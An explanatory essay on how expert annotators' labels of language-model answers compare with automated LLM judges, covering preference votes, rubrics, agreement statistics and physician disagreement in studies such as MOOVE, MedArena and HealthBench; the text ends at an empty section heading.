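# What expert annotators contribute that automated judges lose

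## Expert labels, automated judges and where knowledge can be lost between them

Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, need to know which of a model's answers are good. Almost anyone can judge a birthday poem, but judging an answer about drug doses, a contract clause or a database change takes expertise. For these, developers pay or recruit expert annotators, people with professional training in a field, to label model outputs in that field. A label may be a vote for one of two answers, a score or a completed checklist. Developers use the labels to evaluate models and to train them by rewarding answers like those the experts approved.

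Developers increasingly use automated judges instead of experts to label model outputs. An automated judge is a language model prompted or trained to score or compare those outputs. It costs much less than a doctor, but its labels may not reflect the same professional knowledge, and the scores may not reveal the difference. Experts also disagree with one another, overlook errors and sometimes reward polished answers, so a fair test of a judge also considers expert-expert agreement, which is how often two experts give the same label to the same item.

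### The price of an expert hour

In October 2026 recruiters were advertising up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, $170 for specialists in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for software engineers, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which relayed a Bloomberg report. Mercor, a start-up that sells training data to AI companies, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). In *Metric Match*, Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026) cite a rate of up to $500 an hour for oncologists and note that some labelling tasks take several hours. At that rate, a five-minute label costs about $42.

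Speed matters as much as money. A model in training produces new answers continually, and no panel of oncologists can read them as they appear. *AsymmetryZero* (2026) attributes the spread of automated judges to their ability to evaluate free-form answers at a scale where human annotation was too slow or too expensive.

Automated judges reduce the need for expert labels but never remove it, because checking a judge also requires them. Unell and colleagues tried to reduce the number needed for this check by choosing which items the experts label. Their method searches for a small sample on which several language models agree with the judge about as much as they do on the full set, and people label only that sample. It needed 32.5% fewer human labels on average than random sampling to estimate a judge's reliability equally well.

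### What an expert can hand over

In a pairwise vote the expert reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. The record of that choice is a preference label. For evaluation, developers count how often each model wins. For training, they usually build a reward model, a model that learns from preference labels or rubric scores and whose output then serves to train another model. In the standard recipe for votes, the reward model assigns each answer a number r, and the predicted chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

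1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Training adjusts the numbers until the predictions fit the recorded votes. The formula uses only which answer won, so a doctor's vote for A counts the same whether the doctor rejected B for naming a dangerous dose or for rambling.

With a rating scale, an expert gives a single answer an absolute score. In *ResearchQA* (2025), a benchmark of scholarly questions, experts rated how well an answer covered a given point from 0 ("Not at all") to 4 ("Completely"). Ratings can show that both answers in a pair are bad, which a vote cannot, but they depend on how each expert interprets the scores.

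A rubric is a list of criteria, often weighted, for grading a single answer. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, distinguish analytic rubrics, which score several dimensions separately, from atomic ones, which reduce each criterion to a yes-or-no question. HealthBench, a medical benchmark for which 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria, uses atomic rubrics. *Xpertbench* (2026) uses 15 to 40 weighted checkpoints per task. The score is usually the sum of the weights of the criteria that the answer meets, divided by the total available. With weights of 5, 3 and 2, an answer that meets only the first two criteria scores 0.8. The score can be used to rank models in an evaluation or directly as the reward in training.

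Finally, the expert can write down a reason, such as "the dose is right for an adult, but this patient is nine." This gives more information than any tick or vote, but it is the hardest form to use at scale because a reward model of the kind described above has no input for it. Developers can still use written reasons to find new criteria. Chen and colleagues describe a method that compares a rubric's predictions with experts' inline comments to find what the rubric doesn't cover.

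### How the judge takes over

To replace the expert, a developer gives a language model a prompt containing the question, one or more answers and grading instructions, and asks for a verdict in a fixed format. Early prompts were open-ended requests to rate a response, pick a winner or give an overall score. Developers then found that the verdict depended heavily on how they asked for it, and *AsymmetryZero* traces the resulting move towards more careful protocols and, increasingly, rubrics. The instructions often come straight from the human task. In *ResearchQA*, for example, the judges received the same wording for the ends of the 0 to 4 scale as the experts.

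With a rubric, the judge can check each criterion and quote its evidence, leaving a fixed rule to add up the results and produce the final decision. *EMPA* (2026), which evaluates empathy in dialogue, prefers this arrangement on the grounds that a judge asked for one overall verdict may over-credit fluent writing. The drawback is that the result depends on which criteria the rubric includes.

### Three kinds of expert knowledge

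Some of the knowledge experts use when labeling is factual, such as the maximum dose of a drug, and an automated judge can often match it. Three other kinds of knowledge are harder to pass on to a judge.

**Tacit judgment** is skilled assessment that a person can make reliably but cannot fully state as rules. The idea comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in *Tacit Knowing* (1962), "There are things that we know but cannot tell." A cyclist, for example, keeps her balance without being able to say how. Polanyi's explanation is that we rely on many small clues while attending to the whole they make up, so we know the clues only through the whole. Several of his examples come from medicine. A textbook's list of symptoms is useless until the student has learnt to apply it at the bedside. *The Logic of Tacit Inference* (1966) describes students struggling for weeks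 to see true shapes in an X-ray of a lung. Similarly, a litigator may read a draft settlement letter that is correct in every sentence and sense that its tone will harden the other side. An experienced programmer may look at a working patch and feel that the next person to change it will break it.

Polanyi thought such knowledge could be made partly explicit. A motion study can identify some of the movements in a skill, which helps in training, but the learner still has to discover how to combine them. By analogy, a rubric might recover parts of a tacit judgment but not the whole.

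How large is the part that resists words? Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, tried to measure it in seven fields, among them code and law but not medicine. They collected 2.8 million texts with records of what people had chosen: code changes that a project accepted or turned down, patents that examiners granted or refused. For each task they built a predictor of the human choice from criteria that a program could check or a language model could score from a written description. They compared it with a full model that also learned directly from the texts and the choices. Their yardstick was AUC, the probability that a predictor ranks a chosen text above an unchosen one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The share of preference that fits into words is then

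(AUC of the stated criteria − 0.5) / (AUC of the full model − 0.5).

In code and law, the criteria captured at least 85% of the predictable preference overall, though on individual coding tasks they missed up to 28%. More criteria, better prompts and stronger judges did not close the gap. The researchers do not call the remainder tacit knowledge in Polanyi's sense; they say only that they ruled out several rival explanations. I would add that the 85% may overstate what an expert's own rubric would capture, because algorithms extracted these criteria from thousands of past decisions, and an expert with an afternoon to write a rubric may put down far fewer.

 

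**Knowing what is missing** means noticing an omission, something the answer should contain but doesn't. This differs from catching a commission, something wrong that the answer does contain, because no sentence in the answer shows the fault. A reply about a sudden, severe headache may describe migraine remedies accurately but never tell the reader to seek emergency care. A memo on whether a client can sue may explain the law well but leave out the filing deadline. A patch may change how a program stores its records but include nothing to convert existing ones. Experts can usually name such a gap once they see it, so the skill lies in noticing it.

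**Domain norms** are standards that a profession or project holds its members to, whether or not the task states them. American hospitals teach staff to write "5 mg" and never "5.0 mg", because a reader who misses the decimal point gives ten times the dose. A lawyer in an American court must disclose a binding precedent that goes against the client if the other side has not cited it. In software, Spangher and colleagues found that the criteria that best predicted whether a code change was accepted included having a message that says what changed and why, and serving a single purpose. Most such norms can be stated in a sentence, but there are a great many of them and insiders rarely think to mention them.

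### Where the knowledge drops out

Between the expert's head and the judge's score, knowledge can disappear at three points.

**The label has no place for the problem the expert sees.** The form offers only a vote or a number. *EMPA* points out that scores and votes combine helpfulness, tone, safety and more into one signal. Suppose both answers about the headache leave out the emergency warning. A doctor who must choose will pick the better-written one, and the preference label then counts in favour of an answer the doctor considers unsafe. A reward model trained on many such votes learns to favour good writing.

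**Expert knowledge can be lost because nobody writes it into the criteria**, even when the form has room for it. Chen and colleagues name two kinds of criteria that are easy to leave out. Implicit-expectation criteria cover what users expect but never say, and domain-norm criteria come from professional standards. They also report a mathematical proof that for any fixed, finite list of criteria, there is some true standard of quality that the list fails to predict at all. The proof concerns the worst case, so it is of little use in judging how well a careful rubric does on ordinary questions.

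A rubric can lack weights as well as criteria. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who asks how to get to campus. One answer names two travel options and mentions cost; the other picks a single option and stays under a word limit. Each meets two of the rubric's four criteria. If the two that the fuller answer meets weigh 0.35 each and the other two 0.15 each, the fuller answer wins by 0.70 to 0.30. With the weights reversed, the short answer wins by the same margin. The rubric allows both weightings, so a judge that names a winner has added a value of its own. When the researchers gave GPT-6.1-sol, an OpenAI model, response texts with no stated trade-off, it did not state the premise it had added in 29.8% of 400 such conflicts. Its choice may still match the expert's, so agreement alone cannot show whether the choice came from the rubric.

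A capable automated judge may apply a criterion that nobody wrote down, since language models learn from medical textbooks, statutes and code repositories. Whether it does needs to be tested experimentally.

**The judge has the criterion and misapplies it.** A rubric may ask whether an answer checks for kidney disease before recommending ibuprofen, and the judge may mark this as met because the word "kidney" appears. Polanyi anticipated this problem when he argued that explicit knowledge must itself "rely on being tacitly understood and applied". Pan and colleagues gave six open-weight judges the exact criterion results for pairs of answers and told them to name no winner when the criteria conflicted. With step-by-step reasoning switched off, the judges named one anyway in 9% to 81% of 1,345 conflicts. With reasoning switched on, a partly different set of models broke the rule in only 2 of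 9,720 judgments, so this particular failure looks fixable.

A judge may not read a criterion the way the expert meant it. In a set of human comparisons that involved no language model, Pan and colleagues computed verdicts from each rater's own criterion scores, and these contradicted that rater's overall choice 0.6% of the time. When they used the average scores of other raters instead and kept the rule for computing verdicts fixed, the figure rose to 28.8%. People apply the same criteria differently, so we can only clearly say that a judge has misapplied a criterion when experts agree on how to read it.

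A stronger judge may correct misapplied criteria, but it cannot recover reasons that experts had nowhere to record. *CSPF* (2026) similarly ties the reliability of rubric-based judging to "rubric coverage and the judge model's interpretation of each criterion".

### Measuring agreement

Researchers usually test an automated judge by comparing its labels with an expert's on the same items. For example, the expert and the judge might each mark the same 100 answers as pass or fail.

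| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert passes | 78 | 2 | 80 |
| Expert fails | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

Percent agreement is the share of items that the expert and the judge labeled the same way, which here is 78 + 8, or 86%. That is only six points more than the 80% a judge would get by passing every answer without reading any.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce. If the two raters kept their pass rates but labelled at random, both would pass an answer with probability 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72 and both would fail it with probability 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.02. Chance agreement is therefore 0.74, and

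kappa = (0.86 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74) = 0.12 / 0.26 ≈ 0.46.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The judge that passes everything scores 0.

Macro F1 measures how well the judge recovers each class when the expert's labels are assumed to be correct. The F1 for a class is twice the number of items both raters assigned to it, divided by the sum of the two raters' totals for that class. It is 156/170, or about 0.92, for passes and 16/30, or about 0.53, for fails. Macro F1 is the unweighted average of these two scores, about 0.73, so the rare class counts as much as the common one.

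The second row matters most for safety. The judge passed 12 of the 20 answers that the expert failed, so it missed 60% of the bad answers while agreeing with the expert 86% of the time. The kappa of 0.46 suggests a problem but doesn't show which rater is more lenient. It would be the same if the raters were swapped and the judge failed 12 answers that the expert accepted. None of these statistics shows what the 12 answers have in common, either. Agreement would be 86% whether they were borderline cases that a second expert would also have passed or were all omissions, in which case the judge is missing a whole class of error.

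## What experts' preference votes record

Researchers who test an automated judge against experts usually treat the expert's label as correct. That label is often a vote for one of two answers, so it matters how much of what the expert noticed ends up in the vote. Several groups have collected votes from doctors, programmers and lawyers along with more detailed feedback, such as ratings of the same answers or written reasons. Comparing the votes with that feedback shows what the votes leave out, even before an automated judge is used.

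### Doctors' votes and their own safety ratings

MOOVE (Massive Open Online Validation and Evaluation) is a platform where clinicians compare two answers to a clinical question without knowing which models wrote them. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) analyses 26,804 preference votes from the platform, cast by more than 736 clinicians in over 28 countries on answers from 13 models. The clinicians also rated answers on several criteria, from −2 (dangerous or materially misleading) to +2. A score of −1 means that the answer could mislead or omits key constraints, and the researchers count both −1 and −2 as failures.

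For 5,168 comparisons, the same clinician had both voted and rated the two answers, so the researchers could check each vote against the voter's own ratings. For each criterion, they define the contradiction rate as the share of comparisons in which the chosen answer scored lower than the rejected one. The non-informativeness rate also includes ties. If a doctor votes for answer A but rates A +1 and B +2 on harmlessness, the vote counts toward both rates. If both answers get +2, it counts only toward the non-informativeness rate.

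| Criterion | Contradiction rate | Non-informativeness rate | Ties | Chosen answer scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 4.0% | 46.0% | 42.0% | 54.0% |
| Accuracy | 2.1% | 39.0% | 36.9% | 61.0% |
| Uncertainty management | 4.0% | 45.3% | 41.3% | 54.7% |
| Clinical reasoning | 2.4% | 41.5% | 39.1% | 58.5% |

The last two columns follow from the published rates by subtraction. In 19.8% of comparisons, the chosen answer had no advantage on any safety criterion the clinician rated.

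Elhassan and colleagues then asked what predicts a vote. They fitted a logistic regression to the differences between the two answers, using one group of features at a time. The safety group held the clinician's ratings of accuracy and harmlessness. The surface group held the length of the answer and the clinician's ratings of its clarity and completeness. A third group recorded whether the answer refused the request or escalated the case. The measure of fit was McFadden's pseudo-R²,

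1 − (log-likelihood of the fitted model / log-likelihood of a model with no features),

which is 0 when the features don't help and approaches 1 as the predictions become perfect. It came to 0.551 for the safety group, 0.588 for the surface group and 0.0002 for refusal and escalation. All the features together reached 0.731. The researchers conclude that surface features outweigh safety in clinicians' votes, and that preference is a poor proxy for clinical safety.

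### How far the MOOVE figures support that conclusion

The non-informativeness rate is less worrying than it sounds, because a doctor who finds two answers equally safe can reasonably give both +2 and choose on other grounds, such as which is easier to act on. A tie between two dangerous answers would be a problem, but the rate doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of tie.

Ties are also common on single criteria, even when the answers differ in quality. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had lawyers score answers that a model had written to three different standards. Two answers written to different standards got the same points on a given criterion about three-quarters of the time.

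When a doctor rated the two answers differently for harmlessness, the higher-rated answer won the doctor's vote 93% of the time. For accuracy, the figure was 97%. These percentages may overstate how well votes match ratings, because the same doctor gave both, and someone who has settled on an answer may rate it more generously as a result. Ratings from a second doctor would be a better check, although doctors also disagree with each other.

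In the regressions, surface features alone reach a pseudo-R² of 0.588 and safety ratings alone reach 0.551. Together they reach only 0.731, well below the sum of 1.139, so most of what they explain is shared. Surface features add about 0.18 to what safety ratings explain, and safety ratings add about 0.14 to what surface features explain. These figures are rough because pseudo-R² doesn't divide up exactly, but the small difference between them is weak evidence that either group outweighs the other.

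A more serious problem is that the surface group includes completeness. A doctor who marks an answer down because it never mentions emergency care is using medical knowledge to recognise what is missing. On the rating scale, omitting key constraints is a reason for a −1, so one dangerous omission can lower the completeness, accuracy and harmlessness ratings together. In *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales*, Li, Ganti and colleagues (2025) define completeness as explaining all the necessary steps and evidence, which has little to do with presentation. They studied ordinary users' votes on maths and logic questions and found that completeness, correctness and plausibility were among the best predictors of the winner. If Elhassan and colleagues had grouped completeness with the safety ratings, their surface group would have held only length and clarity, and the comparison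 might well have had the opposite result.

Answer length is more concerning. Winning answers in MOOVE were longer than losing ones, and long answers failed on accuracy about twice as often as short ones (49.6% against 24.1%). This gap is hard to interpret because harder cases may lead to longer answers. Answers to longer case descriptions also failed on accuracy more often than answers to shorter ones (38.7% against 23.7%).

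The ranking of models is the weakest part of the evidence. The paper contrasts the clinicians' favourite model, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 120B, which failed on harmlessness in 18.0% of ratings, with a "more conservative" model that failed in 7.2%. But that second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was the clinicians' second favourite, so they hardly overlooked it. Llama 3.3 70B would be a better example of a safer model that clinicians did not favour. It failed in 6.8% of ratings and ranked next to last in preference among the twelve models in the paper's table. Across those twelve, preference and harmlessness failure are almost unrelated. The correlation works out at about −0.06, although the researchers report −0.61 beside their plot.

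But the models did not all answer the same questions. Clinicians in each specialty chose the models relevant to their work, and models that can read images got more of the image-based cases. Those cases included heart tracings (electrocardiograms, or ECGs), on which 86.9% of answers failed on accuracy. A model's failure rate therefore depends partly on which questions clinicians gave it, as Elhassan and colleagues warn.

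As a remedy, they also reversed the vote whenever a clinician had rated the losing answer higher on harmlessness or accuracy. When they recalculated the ranking, several models changed places. Judging by the contradiction rates, the reversals affected at most about 6% of the comparisons, so the order of the models apparently depends on fairly few votes.

On this evidence, a ranking built from doctors' votes cannot replace a failure rate, because a model can win most of its comparisons and still give dangerous answers. The evidence that doctors prefer good presentation to safety is much weaker.

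### The reasons doctors give

Ratings cover only criteria chosen in advance, but experts who explain their choices in writing can raise any point. *MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a website where clinicians ask their own questions, see answers from two anonymous models and choose A, B, a tie or neither. They can explain their choice in a text box. By November 2025, 357 clinicians had cast 1,571 votes on 12 models, taking a median of 55 seconds per vote.

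Only 153 of the votes, or 9.7%, came with a reason. The researchers used a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to sort each reason into one of five categories. About a third of the reasons concerned depth and detail, and about a fifth concerned accuracy and clinical validity. About a tenth concerned references and up-to-date guidelines, and the rest concerned presentation or were classed as miscellaneous.

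The doctors' comments suggest that favoring detail did not mean caring less about accuracy. One doctor preferred an answer for "including the nuance of if they have psoriasis". This counts as depth and detail, but only someone who knows that psoriasis matters to the treatment would notice that the other answer left it out. Another comment cited a 2024 guideline update on when to start giving bicarbonate, which is a domain norm but was categorized under references. Other reasons were about presentation, including one from a doctor who called the comparison essentially a tie and mentioned clearer formatting. Without the text of the comments, a vote based on the mention of psoriasis counts the same as one based on formatting.

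In a few of the most specialised comments, doctors rejected both answers. One explained that both models had misread a microscope image and that one of them had taken brain tissue for liver. MedArena's "neither" option lets doctors record that verdict. On a platform that forces a choice, the vote would count as a win for the less mistaken model.

The 153 reasons may not be typical of the reasons behind the other votes, since doctors chose whether to write them. A doctor who caught an invented citation is probably more likely to write a reason than one who mildly preferred a layout.

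Wu and colleagues also tested whether style had driven the results. They ranked the models with a Bradley–Terry model, which scores each one's strength using the same formula that reward models apply to answers. They then added each answer's length, its use of headings, lists and bold text, and whether it cited sources. Bold text made an answer more likely to win, and lists made it less likely. Length had no clear effect once the other features were included, even though preferred answers were longer (a median of 4,386 characters against 3,804).

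Controlling for style barely changed the overall ranking (the scores before and after had a correlation of 0.96), but it did change the top positions. According to the main text, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking fell from first to third and Gemini 2.5 Pro rose to first. In a supplementary table that leaves out Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o overtakes Flash Thinking.

Style can influence individual votes even when the ranking is stable. If all the models use bold text about equally often, bold text can decide many comparisons without changing the ranking. This is harmless for someone using the ranking to choose a model, but a reward model learns from the individual votes and could learn to favour bold text.

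### Programmers' and lawyers' reasons

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) required annotators to explain their choices, which was optional in *MedArena*. The dataset, built at NVIDIA, includes 8,857 comparisons of answers to coding questions. Three to five annotators with work experience in software engineering judged each pair of answers. Each annotator either marked one answer as slightly better, better or much better and justified the choice in one or two sentences, or marked both answers as invalid.

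The researchers counted keywords in the annotators' reasons. For code, 55.1% of the reasons used a word associated with correctness, and 54.0% used one associated with clarity and coherence. Words about length or detail appeared in 38.0%, compared with 31.3% for general questions, and words about simplicity or difficulty appeared in 12.5%, compared with 8.6%. The researchers attributed both differences to their guidelines, which told code annotators to check for adequate comments and established coding style. So the reasons partly repeat what the annotators had been told to look for. Domain norms can reach the labels this way, but only if someone writes them into the guidelines.

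The keyword counts are too coarse to show which kind of knowledge the programmers used. "Missing" and "incomplete" count towards correctness along with "wrong" and "false", so the counts mix what an answer left out with what it got wrong. "Thorough" and "comprehensive" count towards verbosity, so praise for thorough checks on user input would count as evidence that programmers care about length.

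Under the guidelines, annotators had to avoid vague statements and phrases such as "I think that". This makes the data cleaner, but annotators often express tacit judgments in just that form, for example "I think this will be hard to maintain." An annotator with that impression must either find a specific fault to name or leave the impression out.

The researchers also kept only the three labels that agreed most on each pair, and discarded the pair if even those three were more than two points apart. In their view, disagreement that large means the task was too subjective or annotators had missed something important. If annotators did miss something, a discarded label may have come from the one programmer who noticed it.

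Even a clear written reason may not be what decided the vote. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), an earlier dataset in the same series, 90.1% of reasons mentioned factors close to the qualities that annotators had been asked to assess, and only 5.9% mentioned style. The researchers attribute this to their instruction to focus on substance. The instruction may have led annotators to vote on substance, but annotators who know they should focus on it will also tend to write about it, whatever swayed them.

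*LegalRewardBench* (2026), a legal dataset, bases every preference label on written reasons. Annotators with legal knowledge first write a rubric for each question. Fixed rules or a language model then score the candidate answers, and the researchers pair up answers whose scores clearly differ. An annotator checks each pair against the rubric, and the researchers keep the pair only if the annotator agrees with the automatic preference. If an annotator prefers the lower-scoring answer for a reason the rubric lacks, the dataset therefore omits both the pair and the reason.

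*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) collected detailed reasons from experts in 44 occupations, including law. The experts compared a model's work with a professional's without knowing which was which, and each comparison took over an hour on average. When Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Grok 4 lost, the most common reason was that the model had not followed the instructions, while GPT-5 lost mainly on formatting. These results pool all the occupations, so they don't show what lawyers in particular noticed.

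### What a vote keeps and drops

Votes can pick up differences in quality that scores miss. In the *JudgmentBench* experiment, 51 practising lawyers worked on 30 tasks of the kind that large firms handle, such as drafting a client email about a merger. For each task, a model had written answers to an "excellent", a "good" and an "intermediate" standard. For some tasks the lawyers voted on pairs of answers, and for others they scored answers against a rubric written by legal experts. Individual votes went to the higher-standard answer 66.9% of the time. Rubric scores put the higher-standard answer ahead only 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half. Scoring also took more than twice as long, with a median of 4.7 minutes against 1.9 for voting.

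Pooling many lawyers' votes cancels much of the noise. The pooled votes nearly reproduced the intended order, with an average rank correlation of 0.908. The rubric's average correlation was 0.150, and adding raters doesn't help a rubric that misses the difference.

Yang and colleagues suggest that a vote may capture qualities that are hard to write down, such as persuasive force. The results by experience don't fit this explanation well. Lawyers with four to seven years in practice chose the intended winner 74.3% of the time, compared with only 55.7% for those with twenty years or more. If votes drew mainly on tacit judgment, the senior lawyers should have done better, though they may have valued something other than what the researchers had told the model to produce.

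Length explains more of the lawyers' preference. The excellent answer was also the longer one in 99.3% of the pairs, so the researchers had 12 of the lawyers rejudge 300 of their earlier pairs, with the weaker answer replaced by a new version that was longer than the excellent one. The excellent answer's share of wins fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. If being longer helps an answer as much as being shorter hurts it, about two-thirds of the original advantage was associated with length. Some of that may be legitimate, because the longer versions may have contained better analysis.

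A vote doesn't record how sure the expert was, either. The lawyers could not declare a tie. They were instructed to choose "even if it feels like a coin toss", and comments were optional. *HelpSteer3-Preference* recovers some of this by having annotators rate how much better the winner is, but the rating still only compares the two answers. If any annotator marks neither answer as valid, the researchers remove the pair, so the dataset doesn't record that verdict.

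A preference vote doesn't show how bad the losing work was. Patwardhan and colleagues took the tasks on which GPT-5 had lost to the human professional and asked other experts how serious the failure was. The most common verdict was that the model's work was usable but weaker. The experts rated it bad or catastrophic in about 29% of cases, including about 3% rated catastrophic, a category that covers failures such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. In another 23%, the new expert thought the model's work was better than the professional's.

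A rating against a fixed standard could have separated usable work from catastrophic work. *SoK* (2026), a review of how people and models grade legal answers, points out that a preference ranks an answer among others but doesn't give it a grade that would stay the same if the others changed.

Even a low rating doesn't identify the specific problem. If two legal memos both leave out the filing deadline, a developer can see from poor completeness scores that something is missing, but can't tell that it is the deadline unless the experts write down their reasons.

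## How far experts agree with one another

Two doctors grading the same answer often give it different labels, so an automated judge cannot match them both. Researchers compare how well a judge agrees with experts to how well the experts agree with each other. The best-known comparison comes from HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. Its records also give some idea of why doctors disagree.

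### HealthBench and the check on its grader

HealthBench contains 5,000 health conversations in 49 languages, which OpenAI wrote with 262 doctors from 60 countries, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. Each conversation ends with a message from the user and has its own rubric, drawn from criteria the doctors wrote. A criterion is worth up to 10 points if it describes something desirable and as low as −10 if it describes an error.

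The automated judge, GPT-4.1, checks the model's answer against one criterion at a time, with the conversation as context. The usual formula for rubric scores then applies, except that errors subtract points. Suppose an answer about chest pain can earn 9 points for telling the user to call an ambulance and 5 for asking when the pain began, and loses 8 for suggesting that the user drive to hospital. An answer that does all three scores (9 + 5 − 8) / 14, or about 0.43.

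OpenAI checked its judge, GPT-4.1, by comparing its decisions with physicians' decisions on the same answers. GPT-4.1 reached a macro F1 of 0.709. According to *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026), agreement ranged from 55% to 75% both between physicians and between the model and physicians. The check covered only the 34 criteria that HealthBench applies to many different conversations, so it doesn't show how well GPT-4.1 applies the thousands of criteria that physicians wrote for individual conversations.

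### Where the physicians' disagreement lies

Borgohain and Mariathas analysed the 60,896 judgments that 186 physicians made for that check. The judgments covered 29,511 cases, each pairing one answer with one criterion, and 94.1% of the cases had exactly two graders.

The graders agreed on 77.5% of cases. Physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time, so two graders labelling at random at that rate would agree on about 65% of cases. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this chance agreement, is roughly 0.37. Doctors also disagree when no AI is involved. Borgohain and Mariathas cite research in which pathologists reading breast biopsies agreed 75.3% of the time, and only 48% of the time on borderline abnormal cells.

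To find the source of the variation, they modeled each label as the sum of an overall average, a physician effect, a criterion effect and a residual for everything else.

| Source of variation in the labels | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Residual | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

The physician effect measures general leniency. Its variance is 0.0043, so a typical physician's pass rate is about 7 percentage points above or below the average. The equivalent figure for criteria is about 17 points. Differences in leniency between doctors therefore explain very little of the disagreement. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of the seven physicians with the most unusual pass rates, the share of disputed cases fell by only 0.06 percentage points.

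The 81.8% residual includes both disagreement between graders and differences in quality that both graders saw, because the model has no term for the answer being graded. The disagreement rate allows a rough split between the two. When two people each give a yes-or-no label, the average variance within a case is half the rate at which they differ, or about 0.11 here. After subtracting the small effect of leniency, disagreement over particular cases makes up about 59% of all the variation in the labels. Roughly another 23% comes from differences between answers on which the graders agreed.

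Borgohain and Mariathas had little success in predicting which cases graders would disagree on. The criterion explained 15.8% of the variation in labels but only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in whether graders disagreed. Disagreement rates did not differ significantly between any two of the 26 medical specialties. Physicians grading within their own specialty disagreed about as much as others, although the researchers had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases that physician had graded. A predictor using features such as the length of the answer and the wording of the criterion reached an AUC of 0.58, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

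Physicians had separately tagged some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they involved. Graders disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the user had left out relevant facts or phrased the question ambiguously, compared with 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty (odds ratio 2.55). Where the only uncertainty was in the medicine itself, graders disagreed on 13.4% of cases (odds ratio 1.01).

This is surprising, since one might expect doctors to disagree most where medical knowledge runs out. Perhaps they agree that an answer should admit uncertainty when the evidence is unsettled, but fill in missing facts differently. If a user asks for a painkiller without saying whether she is pregnant, one doctor may accept general advice with a warning, while another thinks the model should have asked. The second doctor is using knowledge of what is missing, in this case from the question.

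Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that test designers could reduce disagreement by filling such gaps. But they compared different conversations, not versions of the same conversation with and without the missing fact, so their comparison doesn't prove that adding the fact would resolve the disagreement. The tags explain only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement. A benchmark that supplied every relevant fact would also no longer test whether a model detects what the user left out.

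### Why two graders cannot separate judgment from noise

The unexplained disagreement could be tacit judgment, with each doctor noticing something that the criterion doesn't capture, or it could equally be carelessness. Borgohain and Mariathas draw on work on professional judgment by Daniel Kahneman and colleagues. Kahneman and colleagues distinguish pattern noise, which is a person's stable reaction to a particular case, from occasion noise, which would change if the same person saw the case again on another day.

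Suppose Dr Adeyemi marks a criterion as met and Dr Brandt marks it as not met. They may hold different views of what good care requires, in which case each would repeat their own label every time. Or both may find the case close and would give the opposite label half the time. The record would look the same in either case. The variance of the disagreement is the sum of a stable part and a momentary part, which can't be separated with only one label from each expert.

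A third physician's grade would show which doctor is in the minority, and grades from twenty physicians would show how evenly opinion divides. But a ten-to-ten split could still come from firm disagreement or from guessing. Telling these apart requires the same physician to grade the same case twice, some weeks apart, which no physician in the HealthBench data did. In an earlier experiment that Borgohain and Mariathas cite, pathologists who saw the same biopsies a second time repeated a diagnosis of atypia, the borderline category, only 53% of the time. If HealthBench's graders are similarly inconsistent, much of their disagreement comes from individual physicians' judgments changing from one occasion to the next.

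It is easy to test whether an automated judge grades consistently. In *JHealthBench-L*, a Japanese adaptation of 79 HealthBench conversations, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) had an open-weight model, Qwen3.8-27B, grade the same answers twice on criteria that had not changed, and it reversed 7.3% of its verdicts.

Even repeated labels would not isolate tacit judgment. A doctor can give the same label each time because of long experience, an outdated guideline or a misreading of the criterion, and only the doctor's reasons would help to tell these apart. Tacit judgment that most doctors share makes them agree, so the amount of disagreement does not measure how much tacit knowledge the labels contain.

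### Doctors' answers under doctors' criteria

All these figures concern whether an answer meets an existing criterion. Doctors may agree on that and still disagree about what an answer should contain.

HealthBench Professional, which OpenAI released in 2026, gives a hint of how far experts agree with one another. It covers clinical consultations, writing and documentation, and medical research. Doctors wrote the conversations, and about a third of the examples come from doctors looking for weaknesses in the models. Doctors who wrote their own answers, with unlimited time and web access, scored 43.7, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. GPT-5.4 scored 48.1, and 59.0 when it ran inside OpenAI's product for clinicians.

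*ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese benchmark of 2,500 cases with 30 yes-or-no criteria each, provides stronger evidence. Physicians at leading hospitals answered 285 of the cases, and a separate group of physicians graded the answers. On average, the answers met 10.2 of the 30 criteria, or 34%.

Doctors seldom write chat-style answers, and a busy one leaves out whatever seems obvious, while a rubric writer has time to list everything that might matter. The gap between the answers and the rubric therefore doesn't show that the doctors were bad at their jobs. But it is so wide that the answers, the rubric, or both must be a poor record of what doctors consider necessary. Even a judge that applied all 30 criteria perfectly would have this problem.

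Rubrics can also contain their writers' disagreements. While adapting HealthBench, Hisada and colleagues found a conversation whose criteria awarded 7 points for stopping a medication and deducted 10 for the same thing. They attribute such contradictions to several physicians writing criteria that nobody reconciled. A judge can then follow every criterion correctly and still produce a score that no doctor would defend.

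### Agreement in other occupations

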